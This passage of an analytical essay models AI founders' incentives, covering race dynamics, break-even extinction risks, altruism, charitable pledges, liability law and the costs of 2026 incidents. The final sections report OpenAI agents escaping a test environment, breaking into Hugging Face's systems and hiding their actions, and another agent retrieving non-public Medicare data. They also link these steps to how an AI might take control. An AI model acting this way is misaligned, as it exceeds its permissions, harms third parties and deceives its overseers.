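Gan also asks what happens if only one of three companies slows down. A common rule for all three would lengthen the dangerous period from 18 months to 69 and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on this research from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. That 18-point reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves, but it is still very large for one company to make.

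These numbers illustrate a scenario and don't estimate the real danger. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that three companies will race at the assumed speed. Much of the 18-point drop follows from assuming that each company contributes a third of the hazard, since removing one company's share would lower the risk to about 60% even if its rivals changed nothing.

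A late entrant has a better excuse if the danger depends only on the most advanced firm. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes this in a model of two firms, so the firm that is behind adds no direct risk until it overtakes the leader. If the danger does come mainly from the world's most capable system, a company with the fifth-best model may be nearly harmless, unless the leader speeds up to stay ahead of it. But every extra company adds another chance of disaster if any sufficiently capable system could escape its owner's control.

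### A guess at one founder's odds

There appears to be only one published attempt to put numbers on a lab head's own prospects. *Letter to Heads of AI labs*, an open letter addressed to Musk, Altman, Amodei and a dozen or so others in October 2025, puts the chance of superintelligence arriving by 2030 at 25%. If it does, the letter estimates a 30% chance of human extinction and a 40% chance of a permanent world dictatorship run by the winner. It gives the lab head reading it a one-in-three chance of being that winner.

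Multiplying these guesses gives the reader a 7.5% chance of dying in an extinction, a 3.3% chance of ruling the world and a 6.7% chance of living under someone else's rule. The letter gives higher chances of wealth alone, with 25% for becoming a trillionaire while the race continues and 15% for ending up with hundreds of billions after AI progress stalls. The writer wouldn't take the deal, partly because a trillionaire whose rivals are still racing will face the same gamble again within five years.

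The writer admits that all the numbers are "non-robust guesswork" and tells readers to substitute their own. Even if they were accurate, comparing 7.5% with 3.3% would settle little. The comparison treats ruling the world as exactly as good as extinction is bad, which a particular founder may or may not believe. It also uses the total risk of extinction. A commenter pointed out that quitting would reduce the founder's chance of a dictatorship from 3.3% to zero, but asked how it would reduce the chance of extinction.

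The entry condition gives a rough answer. With γ = 1, if dictatorship is worth as much as winning was in the earlier example, a 3.3% chance of it would justify just under three points of added risk. The founder should quit only if their own company accounts for more than about a third of the 7.5%. With γ = 2, they should quit if it adds more than a twentieth of a point. (Both figures leave out the money, which would make quitting less attractive.)

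Someone replying to the commenter suggested that a lab head who quit could do far more than remove one company. The former head could work full-time to persuade their contacts, and then the public, that extinction was coming, and even run for office to get a pause. A famous founder who did that might lower *q* as well as Δ. The person replying conceded that the letter contained no detailed plan for this.

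### Whether the rivals would go ahead

Builders who use the excuse that someone else would build it anyway assume their rivals' behaviour is fixed, but some of those rivals may be continuing for the same reason. A critic in Samin's forum thread rejected the claim that AGI is coming whether people like it or not. The critic argued that if the public knew what people on that forum know, the leading companies couldn't carry on and AGI would not arrive for a while.

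Fudenberg and Koh show that even firms interested only in profit may pause. In their model, safety research advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible when the better of two firms' systems gets too far ahead of it. Both firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, the leading firm pauses until safety catches up, because a disaster would end its own profits too. At intermediate levels, either racing or pausing can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Two firms that would both have been content to wait can then keep racing because each fears the other will.

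Restraint is harder to maintain if firms can hide their progress. A company that secretly keeps working during a pause can build a large lead before its rival notices, so each has more reason to cheat. So a founder who doubts that rivals would honour an agreement isn't necessarily making excuses. Knowing a rival's capabilities helps maintain restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can watch one another and react. It usually raises the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards.

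Founders often name China as the rival that would never stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that a country always does better by racing. It models two states that can either pause or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. If losing control would be bad enough compared with the benefits of victory, both pause out of self-interest. If it would be somewhat less bad, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so. If it would be less bad still, two evenly matched states race. In the remaining case, the leader pauses and the state behind uses the opportunity to keep racing, which is what a cautious founder fears. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

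Yudkowsky and Soares have a simpler test of whether a builder is sincere. Someone who thought superintelligence would probably be horrible whether China or America built it would at least bring up a treaty. They also point out that people didn't give China as the reason when OpenAI began. Amodei and Altman have since called for a slower pace across the industry, which a founder trapped in an unwanted race would have good reason to do.

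### The careful entrant

Safety-minded companies say that they make the world safer, which is a better defence than saying that they make no difference. If a careful company wins in place of a reckless one, or persuades the others to copy its precautions, its entry may lower the overall risk. In that case, a purely selfish builder should enter even without a prize, and bystanders should be glad of it.

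Suppose again that the existing companies would cause extinction with a probability of 20%. A new company has a 30% chance of winning, and its AI would be half as dangerous, with a 10% risk. If the others carry on as before, the total risk is 70% of 20% plus 30% of 10%, or 17%, which is three points lower than without the new company. But if its arrival makes the others hurry and their risk rises to 25%, the total becomes 20.5%. Any rise of more than about four points in the others' risk outweighs the benefit, so a company can be much safer than its rivals and still increase the total risk by joining them.

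Tan finds this defence in statements by three founders. Amodei has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Musk presented xAI as a correction to companies such as OpenAI and Google, and Altman has described AGI led by a democratic America as protection against authoritarian alternatives. Tan reads all three as claims to be better at safety, though Altman's seems to be at least as much about who should hold power.

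If five founders each enter because they trust themselves more than the other four to build AI safely, at least four are mistaken, and all five have joined the race. Founders who underestimate their own abilities don't offset these mistakes, because they stay out. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic person decides, and that person is quite likely to be too optimistic. The blogger Sean Goedecke describes the state of mind that can result: a researcher who believes they can build an aligned AI should work day and night, terrified that someone elsewhere will finish a misaligned one first.

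One of the five may still be right. Evidence that its rivals had adopted its precautions would help show this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but it finds little evidence about how well these work in the long run.

Even a company that starts out the most careful must keep up with the others to have any influence. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone's capabilities are known, the leader is only as safe as its lead allows. With *e* at 0.45, a team whose lead was a tenth of the ground it would lose by being fully safe would choose a safety level of just 0.22. So a founder who entered the race out of caution could end up taking nearly the same risks as everyone else.

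Tan's formula shows why worrying about extinction may not help. A player who expects to be safer than the rival has an extra incentive to deploy first, equal to the harm from a disaster multiplied by the difference in safety. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it grows the worse the player thinks extinction would be. It depends only on what the player believes, so a founder who is wrong about their own competence has the same incentive as one who is right.

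## Builders who care about other people

The builder in the calculations so far counts only their own life and spending. Few people are that selfish, and a founder who joins the race to make it safer presumably cares about other people. Concern for others changes the risk a builder would accept, but it doesn't always lower it.

### Adding everyone else to the sum

Write α (alpha) for the weight a builder gives to each other person's welfare, when their own has a weight of 1. At α = 0 the builder is completely selfish, and at α = 1 a stranger matters to them as much as they do themselves. There are *N* other people. If B is the value of the builder's own life and O is the value of each other person's, the break-even probability becomes

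*p\** = 1 − [B(no AI) + α*N* × O(no AI)] ÷ [B(success) + α*N* × O(success)].

A builder's concern for other people applies equally to their gains and their losses, so a builder who dreads eight billion deaths should also be glad if eight billion lives improve.

Suppose γ = 1 and success raises the builder's consumption ten-thousandfold and that of 8.2 billion others tenfold. As before, everyone starts with an average American's consumption, although most people in the world have less. If α is one billionth, α*N* is 8.2. The world without AI is then worth 6 + 8.2 × 6, or 55.2, to the builder, and success is worth 15.2 + 8.2 × 8.3, or 83.3. The break-even probability is 1 − 55.2/83.3, or 34%.

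The table gives other weights, and adds the already rich builder with γ = 2. All the figures are original calculations.

| Weight on each other person (α) | Strangers who together matter as much as the builder | Starts at the average, γ = 1 | Already rich, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61% | about 1 in 7,000 |
| One ten-billionth | 10 billion | 50% | 6% |
| One billionth | 1 billion | 34% | 12% |
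| One hundred-millionth | 100 million | 28% | 13% |

A builder with the weight in the last row would let 90 million strangers die to save their own life, which most people would call monstrous. Yet this builder would want to stop at almost exactly the same risk as a bystander, because even a tiny concern for each person adds up to a large one across 8.2 billion people.

Concern for others, however, never lowers the builder's risk threshold below the bystanders'. The formula gives a weighted average of the builder's selfish threshold and the bystanders' own, and more concern gives the bystanders' threshold more weight. With γ = 1, even a perfectly altruistic builder would accept a 28% risk of killing everyone for a tenfold rise in everyone's consumption. For the rich builder with γ = 2, concern for others raises the threshold, because other people still have a lot to gain.

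Charitable gifts suggest that α is often far higher than one hundred-millionth, the last weight in the table. Suppose someone on an average American income gives $100 to a person who lives on a fiftieth as much. With γ = 1, the money does the recipient fifty times as much good as it would do the giver, so the gift makes sense if α is at least 1/50, which is two million times the last weight in the table.

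But concern for one stranger may not add up across billions. Someone who would run into the road to save a child doesn't feel a million times more strongly about a million children. The formula depends only on α*N*, the weight of all other people together, which could be small even for a kind person. If all other people together matter to a builder as much as their own life, α*N* is 1 and the threshold is 49%.

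### Concern in a race

Concern for others counts much more heavily against joining a race. In the earlier example, rivals created a 20% risk of extinction and would deliver the tenfold gain anyway if things went well. Bystanders wanted no added risk, so concern for them moves the added risk the builder will accept towards zero instead of towards 28%.

A selfish builder with γ = 1 and a 30% chance of winning would accept up to 16 percentage points of added risk. By the same calculation, the limit falls to 9.6 points if α is one ten-billionth, 2.1 points if it is one billionth, and 0.24 points if it is one hundred-millionth. So a founder who cares about people even slightly and still joins such a race needs to believe that their company adds almost no danger or that it does something for people that its rivals wouldn't.

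### The unborn and the other dangers

Caring about future generations can greatly lower the threshold. If ordinary progress would eventually make them as well off as AI would, they gain nothing from the project's success but lose everything if it fails. If a builder gives them, collectively, as much weight as everyone now alive, the 28% threshold falls to 14%. If they get nine times as much weight, it falls to 2.8%.

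Häggström cites an estimate by Bostrom that the Earth could still be home to 10^16 people, about 1.2 million times the present population. Giving all of them full weight would lower the threshold to about 1 in 4.4 million, assuming AI would not make them any richer. If AI made each of them ten times richer too, the threshold would go back to 28%, however many of them there were.

Other dangers raise the threshold. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a war or an engineered virus will wipe out humanity if nobody builds the AI, and that the AI would prevent this. The threshold then rises from 28% to 35%. For somebody who cares overwhelmingly about future generations, it rises from 1 in 4.4 million to about 10%. Almost all that matters to that person is whether humanity survives, and building the AI improves the odds as long as it is less dangerous than the disasters it prevents.

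Cures for disease have a similar effect. A middle-aged bystander with γ = 1 would accept a 64% risk of extinction if success added 40 years to everyone's life, and a builder who cared enough about other people would accept about the same risk. That is more than the 61% the selfish builder would accept for money alone. So caring about other people doesn't necessarily make a builder cautious if they expect AI to end cancer and ageing.

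### Thresholds chosen for everyone

Some people have tried to name a risk that would be acceptable for humanity as a whole. In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a "Faust parameter", named after the scholar who sold his soul to the devil for knowledge. A person's Faust parameter is the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everybody could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson confessed that his own might be as high as 2%.

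Aaronson was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, but the reasons he gives are mainly curiosity and wonder, and have little to do with money. He writes that an AI clever enough to be terrifying might also prove theorems that people can't, or explain what came before the Big Bang, and he asks readers whether they wouldn't like to find out. He also says he has long been pessimistic about war, climate change and democracy, and wants to see whether AI can help. Häggström treats this second hope as the reason for accepting a 2% risk of catastrophe, but Aaronson defines the 2% as the risk he would accept in order to learn the answers to such questions as what came before the Big Bang.

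Some readers took the 2% as a forecast. Aaronson explained in a follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, that it was only the risk he would tolerate, and then gave a forecast that happened to be about the same. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2%, and thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. He concluded that research should continue, with extreme caution. One commenter on the first post had already objected that nobody could reasonably put the danger below 30%. Someone who put the danger that high and shared Aaronson's 2% tolerance would have to oppose the technology.

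Answers to deep questions are also an odd reason to put everyone at risk. A theoretical computer scientist would get far more out of a proof that *P* ≠ *NP*, the most famous open problem in his field, than a bus driver would. Aaronson doesn't stand to make a fortune here, but he has an interest in such answers that most of the people sharing the risk lack.

Häggström first calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which he considers a great many for a single product. Counting Bostrom's 10^16 future people raises the figure to 10 billion. He doesn't treat either number as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. For example, crossing the street has some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a world war. He declines to name his own Faust parameter, but says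 it is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages.

The 8,000 deaths have the same dollar value as a one-in-a-million risk to each person, though they sound much worse. At $10 million a life, that risk costs an American $10. Across eight billion people, this comes to $80 billion, the same as 8,000 deaths at $10 million each. A product worth more than $10 to everyone would pass this test, although people would have no chance to refuse it, and the test would count a one-in-a-million risk of extinction as no worse than 8,000 separate fatal accidents.

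Häggström's warning about repeated releases applies to a Faust parameter too. If each release carries an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity is more likely to be extinct than alive after the 35th. For the total risk of 35 releases to stay at 2%, each could carry a risk of at most about 1 in 1,700.

### What the founders have promised to give away

The best-known evidence that builders care about other people is the promise by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their shares. The donation would be worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. However, Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders can withdraw the promise, and that it is worth only as much as the shares are.

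Anthropic's founders were interested in charity long before they were rich. Dario Amodei was a student in 2010 when he became the 43rd person to join Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least a tenth of their income to effective causes. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) counts at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees among the members, including two other founders, as well as Hubinger and Coxon. A student has little to gain from such a promise, so Amodei's pledge is better evidence of character than a billionaire's announcement. But it doesn't prove good conduct, since Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also joined and later went to prison for fraud.

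Keeping their promise may do little to change the founders' incentives. If a selfish builder who gains ten-thousandfold must give away 80% of the new fortune and gets no satisfaction from giving, the builder's consumption still rises two-thousandfold. With γ = 1, the break-even probability falls only from 61% to 56%. The builder would have to give away 99.9% of the new fortune to lower it to the bystanders' 28%.

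A founder who enjoys giving may have more reason to gamble. Amodei's part of the pledge was worth nearly $16 billion at the offer price, and most of that value would disappear if the company stopped building new systems. If he hopes to spend it on curing diseases, he would lose those cures as well as his own money in a halt.

Bystanders' incentives would barely change either. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Splitting that fund and the founders' 80% equally among everyone in the world would give each person about $23. Giving the money to the poorest people would do far more good, but it wouldn't make the average bystander much more willing to accept the gamble.

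Earlier promises of this kind have a mixed record. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, have joined the Giving Pledge, a promise to donate at least half of one's wealth. Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025) cites an Institute for Policy Studies finding that the combined wealth of the original American members had grown by 283% in 15 years. Much of their giving had gone to private foundations. The members can still give the money away later, but so far many have got richer faster than they have donated.

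Some gifts are harder to take back. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna invested early in Anthropic. According to KSL, they moved their stake into a nonprofit so they wouldn't personally profit from it. Amodei may have started to do something similar. Financial Express reports that he can vote 4.6 million shares held by donor-advised funds, which are accounts that set money aside for charity. If those shares were his own gifts, he has given away about 2% of his holding.

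### Limits on profit and control

OpenAI once had a rule that left less of the decision to its leaders. It began as a nonprofit, and when it set up a commercial arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment. Any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Such a cap could change a builder's incentives more than the 80% pledge does. If the builder in the earlier example could raise their consumption only a hundredfold, the selfish break-even probability would fall from 61% to 43%.

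OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares when it restructured in October 2025. Investors had wanted a change, and Weber and Renbarger (2025) wrote in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* that much of the company's valuation, then as high as $500 billion, depended on the conversion. A cap costs investors nothing while a company is small, but by the time this one looked as if it might cost them a lot, they had the power to bargain it away.

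The nonprofit survived and is now called the OpenAI Foundation. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that it controls OpenAI and received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. However, its legal control may be hard to use. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days.

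Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' interests with a wider public purpose. Its share structure lets the founders put that purpose first. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the founders may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. But nothing obliges them to make such decisions. Although the trust that elects most of the board is meant to check them, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

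The founders can give away shares without losing this control. According to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, each keeps a vote on how to use their special share as long as they hold at least 2% of the ordinary shares they had when the company went public, so a founder could donate 98% and have as much say as before. Amodei has set a higher standard. In a passage of his January 2026 essay quoted by the blogger cyanbane in *soup of numbers and operations*, he wrote that those leading the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power".

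### When generosity and self-interest agree

We learn about a person's motives from acts that a selfish person would avoid. Suppose a reader thinks a founder is equally likely to be caring or selfish. Selfish founders might make a revocable pledge because it pleases staff and regulators. If 60% of them would do so, along with 90% of caring founders, then a pledge raises the chance that this founder is caring only from 50% to 60%. If half of caring founders but only 5% of selfish ones would make a large irrevocable gift, then a gift raises the chance from 50% to 91%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the sacrifice an act requires matters more than how generous it sounds.

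For the same reason, the decision to build AI is weak evidence of whether a builder cares about other people. With γ = 1, a caring builder who starts at the average would go ahead at any risk up to 28%, and a selfish one at any risk up to 61%. Both would build if they thought the risk was 20%, and they would choose differently only if they thought it was between 28% and 61%. For the already rich builder with γ = 2, building at a 5% risk would even be evidence of caring, because the selfish builder would stop and the caring one would continue.

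Builders' essays are also weak evidence that they care about other people. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes how AI could transform the world for the better. Someone who hoped to cure diseases would write it, but so would someone who needed to attract researchers and investors. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, warns that it is "deeply unclear" whether humanity is mature enough for the power it is about to receive. A warning is a little more convincing, since it may frighten customers or invite regulation, but it can also advertise how powerful the product is.

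The same goes for Anthropic's prospectus. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of "Company Purpose", the company's term for developing AI for humanity's benefit, and also finds a warning that advanced AI could pose existential risks. An honest company would tell investors about such a danger, but so would one that only wanted to avoid being sued for hiding it.

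A company could offer much better evidence that it cares about other people by slowing down alone and letting its rivals take its customers. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. A selfish founder would refuse to slow down alone because it could hurt the share price, but a caring one might also refuse, for fear that a more reckless company would take the lead.

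## Disasters the builder survives

Many AI failures would fall between extinction and success, the only two outcomes considered so far. An AI system might shut down a country's hospitals for a month, or help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people, and the builder would still be alive to be investigated. A *survivable disaster* is a serious AI failure after which the builder, the courts and the public still exist.

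After such a disaster, a founder could lose a fortune, a company and a reputation, and might go to prison, while most other people would lose some income or nothing at all. (The dead would lose more than the founder. But if a million people died, each bystander's chance of being one of them would be about 1 in 8,000, too small to affect the figures below.)

### A third outcome

Write *d* for the probability of a survivable disaster and U(disaster) for the value of a person's life after it. Success now has a probability of 1 − *p* − *d*. Extinction still adds nothing, so the break-even probability of extinction becomes

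*p\** = 1 − U(no AI) ÷ U(success) − *d* × [1 − U(disaster) ÷ U(success)].

The last term is new. It lowers the acceptable risk of extinction, and it grows as the disaster becomes more likely or more painful.

For the builder who starts at average consumption, with γ = 1, life is worth 6 without AI and 15.2 after a ten-thousandfold gain. Suppose there is also a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves the builder with one hundredth of average consumption, or about $400 a year. Hardly any American lives on so little, but the figure can stand for the combined effect of prison, debt and disgrace. Life after the disaster is worth 6 + ln(1/100), or 1.4. Including this 30% chance lowers the builder's highest acceptable risk of extinction from 61% to 33%.

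The table compares this builder with others. All the figures are original calculations with γ = 1.

| Person | Consumption after the disaster (US average = 1) | Break-even probability without the disaster | With a 30% chance of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder who starts at the average | 1/100 | 61% | 33% |
| Builder who starts at the average | 1 | 61% | 42% |
| Builder who is already rich | 1/100 | 35% | 7% |
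| Builder who is already rich | 1 | 35% | 14% |
| Bystander | 1/2 | 28% | 17% |
| Bystander | 1 | 28% | 19% |

The gap between the first builder and the bystander roughly halves, and the rich builder becomes more cautious than the bystander. A founder who already has a fortune and fears losing it may therefore be safer to have in charge than one who is still poor.

But the builder who starts at the average is now slightly more willing to risk failure, requiring at least a 37% chance of success instead of 39%. Ruin is nearly as bad as death for this builder, so a 30% chance of ruin mostly replaces a risk of extinction that the builder would have accepted anyway.

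A real founder might lose much less. When a company fails, its shareholders normally lose only what they invested, and a founder who sold some shares earlier can keep the money. Founders can prepare for financial loss more easily than for prison. If the builder in the first row had put aside enough to live on 280 times the average, as each of Anthropic's founders can after the share sale, the limit would fall only to about 54%.

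With γ = 2, even a 1% chance of living on $400 a year would stop the project because, under this function, such poverty is much worse than death. As before, we shouldn't trust the function for very low incomes.

### When the harm exceeds what a company owns

A company can't pay out more than it has. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 exactly like one that creates a liability of $30,000. In another of his examples, an electricity company with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the most it can lose is $100 million. It may also spend too little on making the plant safe.

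In Shavell's model, the best level of care minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm. Suppose a company can spend $1.5 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The precaution prevents $10 million of expected harm, so the company should take it. But if the company has only $100 million, the precaution reduces its expected payments by just $1 million, so the company will skip it.

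Whether a company takes the precaution also depends on the legal rule. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it took too little care. If the law requires the precaution, a company that skips it faces a 2% chance of losing $100 million, an expected loss of $2 million. Taking the precaution removes that loss entirely, so the company will spend the $1.5 million. Shavell finds that a negligence rule can therefore produce proper care even when the harm is somewhat larger than the company's assets, but not if the assets are too small.

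MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that Shavell treats the cost of care as non-monetary. The judgment-proof problem may be a little less severe for an AI company that pays for safety in cash, because if a disaster would bankrupt the company, some of the money it spends on safety would otherwise have gone to the victims.

Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in late 2026, which would cover 125,000 deaths at $10 million a life. But its shares would be worth much less after a disaster. It had about $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), enough to cover only 13,000 deaths. In an article for the magazine Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for them all, so it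 would have no financial reason to care whether the system killed one million people or two million. Extinction is the extreme case, because it would kill all eight billion people and leave nobody to collect damages.

Insurance could help if the law required it, but companies have little reason to buy enough of it voluntarily. In an example from Shavell, 70% of the premium for $100,000 of cover would go towards losses that a person with $30,000 could never have paid. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers requiring people to have enough assets or insurance before they do something dangerous. Compulsory insurance tends to improve safety if insurers can see how careful their customers are, but it can make customers less careful if insurers can't. A minimum asset requirement may also shut out small firms whose work is worth the risk, and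 in AI it would favor the largest companies.

### Charging for the warnings

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making companies pay for extinction in advance. He observes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible, and he calls these risks uninsurable. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, he wants the court to add *punitive damages*, which are damages beyond the victim's own loss. This would "pull forward" the liability that no court could enforce after a catastrophe. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

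Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction and a 10% chance of first causing a smaller accident for the same reasons. At $10 million a life, the expected harm from extinction is $80 billion. For the builder to expect to pay that much, a court would have to award $800 billion after the smaller accident.

This award would take nearly two thirds of OpenAI's value. If the risk of extinction were above about 1.6 in a million, the same calculation would give an award larger than the company's value, and Shavell's problem would return. The 10% risk Hubinger talks about is tens of thousands of times higher. Punitive damages could still frighten a company, because it might lose everything over an accident that killed nobody. But they couldn't make it fear a 10% risk of extinction much more than a risk of two in a million.

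Weil has since added strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College notice (2026) for a talk he gave in February. An insurer might refuse to cover a very capable model until the company could show that the model was safe.

The proposal also depends on a warning arriving before the catastrophe. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability deals poorly with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to cause smaller accidents first. He also thinks it would be neither fair nor practical to make the first company in a race pay for harm done by the companies it provoked into hurrying. Liability would therefore leave out much of the danger that one more company can add.

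Another objection is that companies might prevent the warnings without preventing the catastrophe. In a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his proposal, Weil agrees that this could happen, so he would make the size of the award depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm is connected to the larger risk. A company should pay a lot if the precautions that would have prevented an accident would also have made extinction much less likely, and little extra if they would have made no difference to extinction. The rule is sensible, but a judge would need to know why a model misbehaved and what a more capable one would have done, and AI researchers often disagree about both.

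A commenter there worried, more cynically, that a family will sue over one negligent death but perhaps nobody will dare to mention a million. A company that ran a country's hospitals and armed forces might be too important to bankrupt.

AI policy experts Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because he thinks liability addresses the core problem directly. For the risk of extinction, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung have the better case, because a regulator can act before anyone is harmed.

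### What the 2026 incidents cost

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of what builders risk from failures they survive. In the best known, roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a July intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face didn't sue. Its chief executive said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and asked instead for $100 million worth of computing power, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. Even the full amount would be less than one day of OpenAI's revenue.

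Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued in September for an order to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. California sued in November, asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from practices the state considers dangerous, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has found.

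Bonk (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* that California is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The state says there were 80 incidents. If each counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, which OpenAI takes in about every two minutes. The total would be far higher if the court counted every customer who relied on a misleading promise about safety. A court order could cost OpenAI more than either total, because it might slow the development of new models.

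The other major incident was in Australia, where in June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge the company with a crime, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026).

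The Australian government has since accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that AI companies will have to report misbehaving models immediately and answer to a regulator that can penalize them. The government will also consider changes to criminal law, and it plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Because the new rules would apply to AI companies generally, the incident may burden OpenAI's rivals nearly as much as OpenAI.

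In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has been investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, it sent them legal demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. It also plans to question their top executives, according to an unnamed source in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC confirmed the investigation but didn't say whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). As of early December, no court or regulator appears to have fined either company over these incidents, and no executive appears to have faced charges.

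OpenAI's largest known direct expense is its own investigation. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* puts the expense at more than $500,000 a day, to search 50 petabytes of records for other intrusions. The company has already notified more than 100 organisations. A year of this would cost about $180 million, less than 0.4% of revenue. Moving a quarter of its production engineers to security work and pausing some training probably cost OpenAI more.

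Lost customers are harder to find. OpenAI's sales to businesses took off in the quarter of the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. An analysis in September found that about 120,000 companies that use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools were splitting their spending roughly evenly, up from a quarter going to OpenAI at the start of the year. OpenAI's growth then stalled, and by the end of November its annualized revenue was still about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal forecast. But Hindustan Times' sources blame this largely on the disappointing launch of a new model, GPT-6.2.

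The incidents may have had more effect on investors. By November, OpenAI had raised less than half of the $30 billion it originally wanted, and it put off its share sale until 2027. Altman cited worries about AI safety as one reason. But the company was already considering a delay in June, before the Hugging Face intrusion, because technology shares were so volatile (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers*, 2026). Hetzscholdt (*Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO*, 2026) also thinks safety was only one of several reasons, along with mounting losses and the cost of computing. Investors still valued OpenAI at almost 50% more than in March.

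Anthropic's founders did even better. Their company had incidents of its own and was under FTC investigation when it went public. After a rocky start, its shares were trading 45% above the offer price by early December. At the December price, Amodei's stake would be worth about $28.5 billion.

The builders have lost very little so far, though some of the lawsuits could take years. These incidents were mild, and a disaster that killed thousands of people might be treated very differently. But a selfish founder who watched the events of 2026 would have learned that an AI company can break into a government's computers and still be worth over a trillion dollars.

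### When fear of ruin prevents extinction

Bystanders benefit most from a builder's fear of ruin if survivable disasters and extinction have the same causes. The Hugging Face intrusion probably had some of the causes that extinction would have. The agents got out of a closed test environment, broke into another company's systems and tried to hide what they had done. An AI trying to take control of the world might need to do all of these things, so a company that learned to prevent them might also make extinction less likely.

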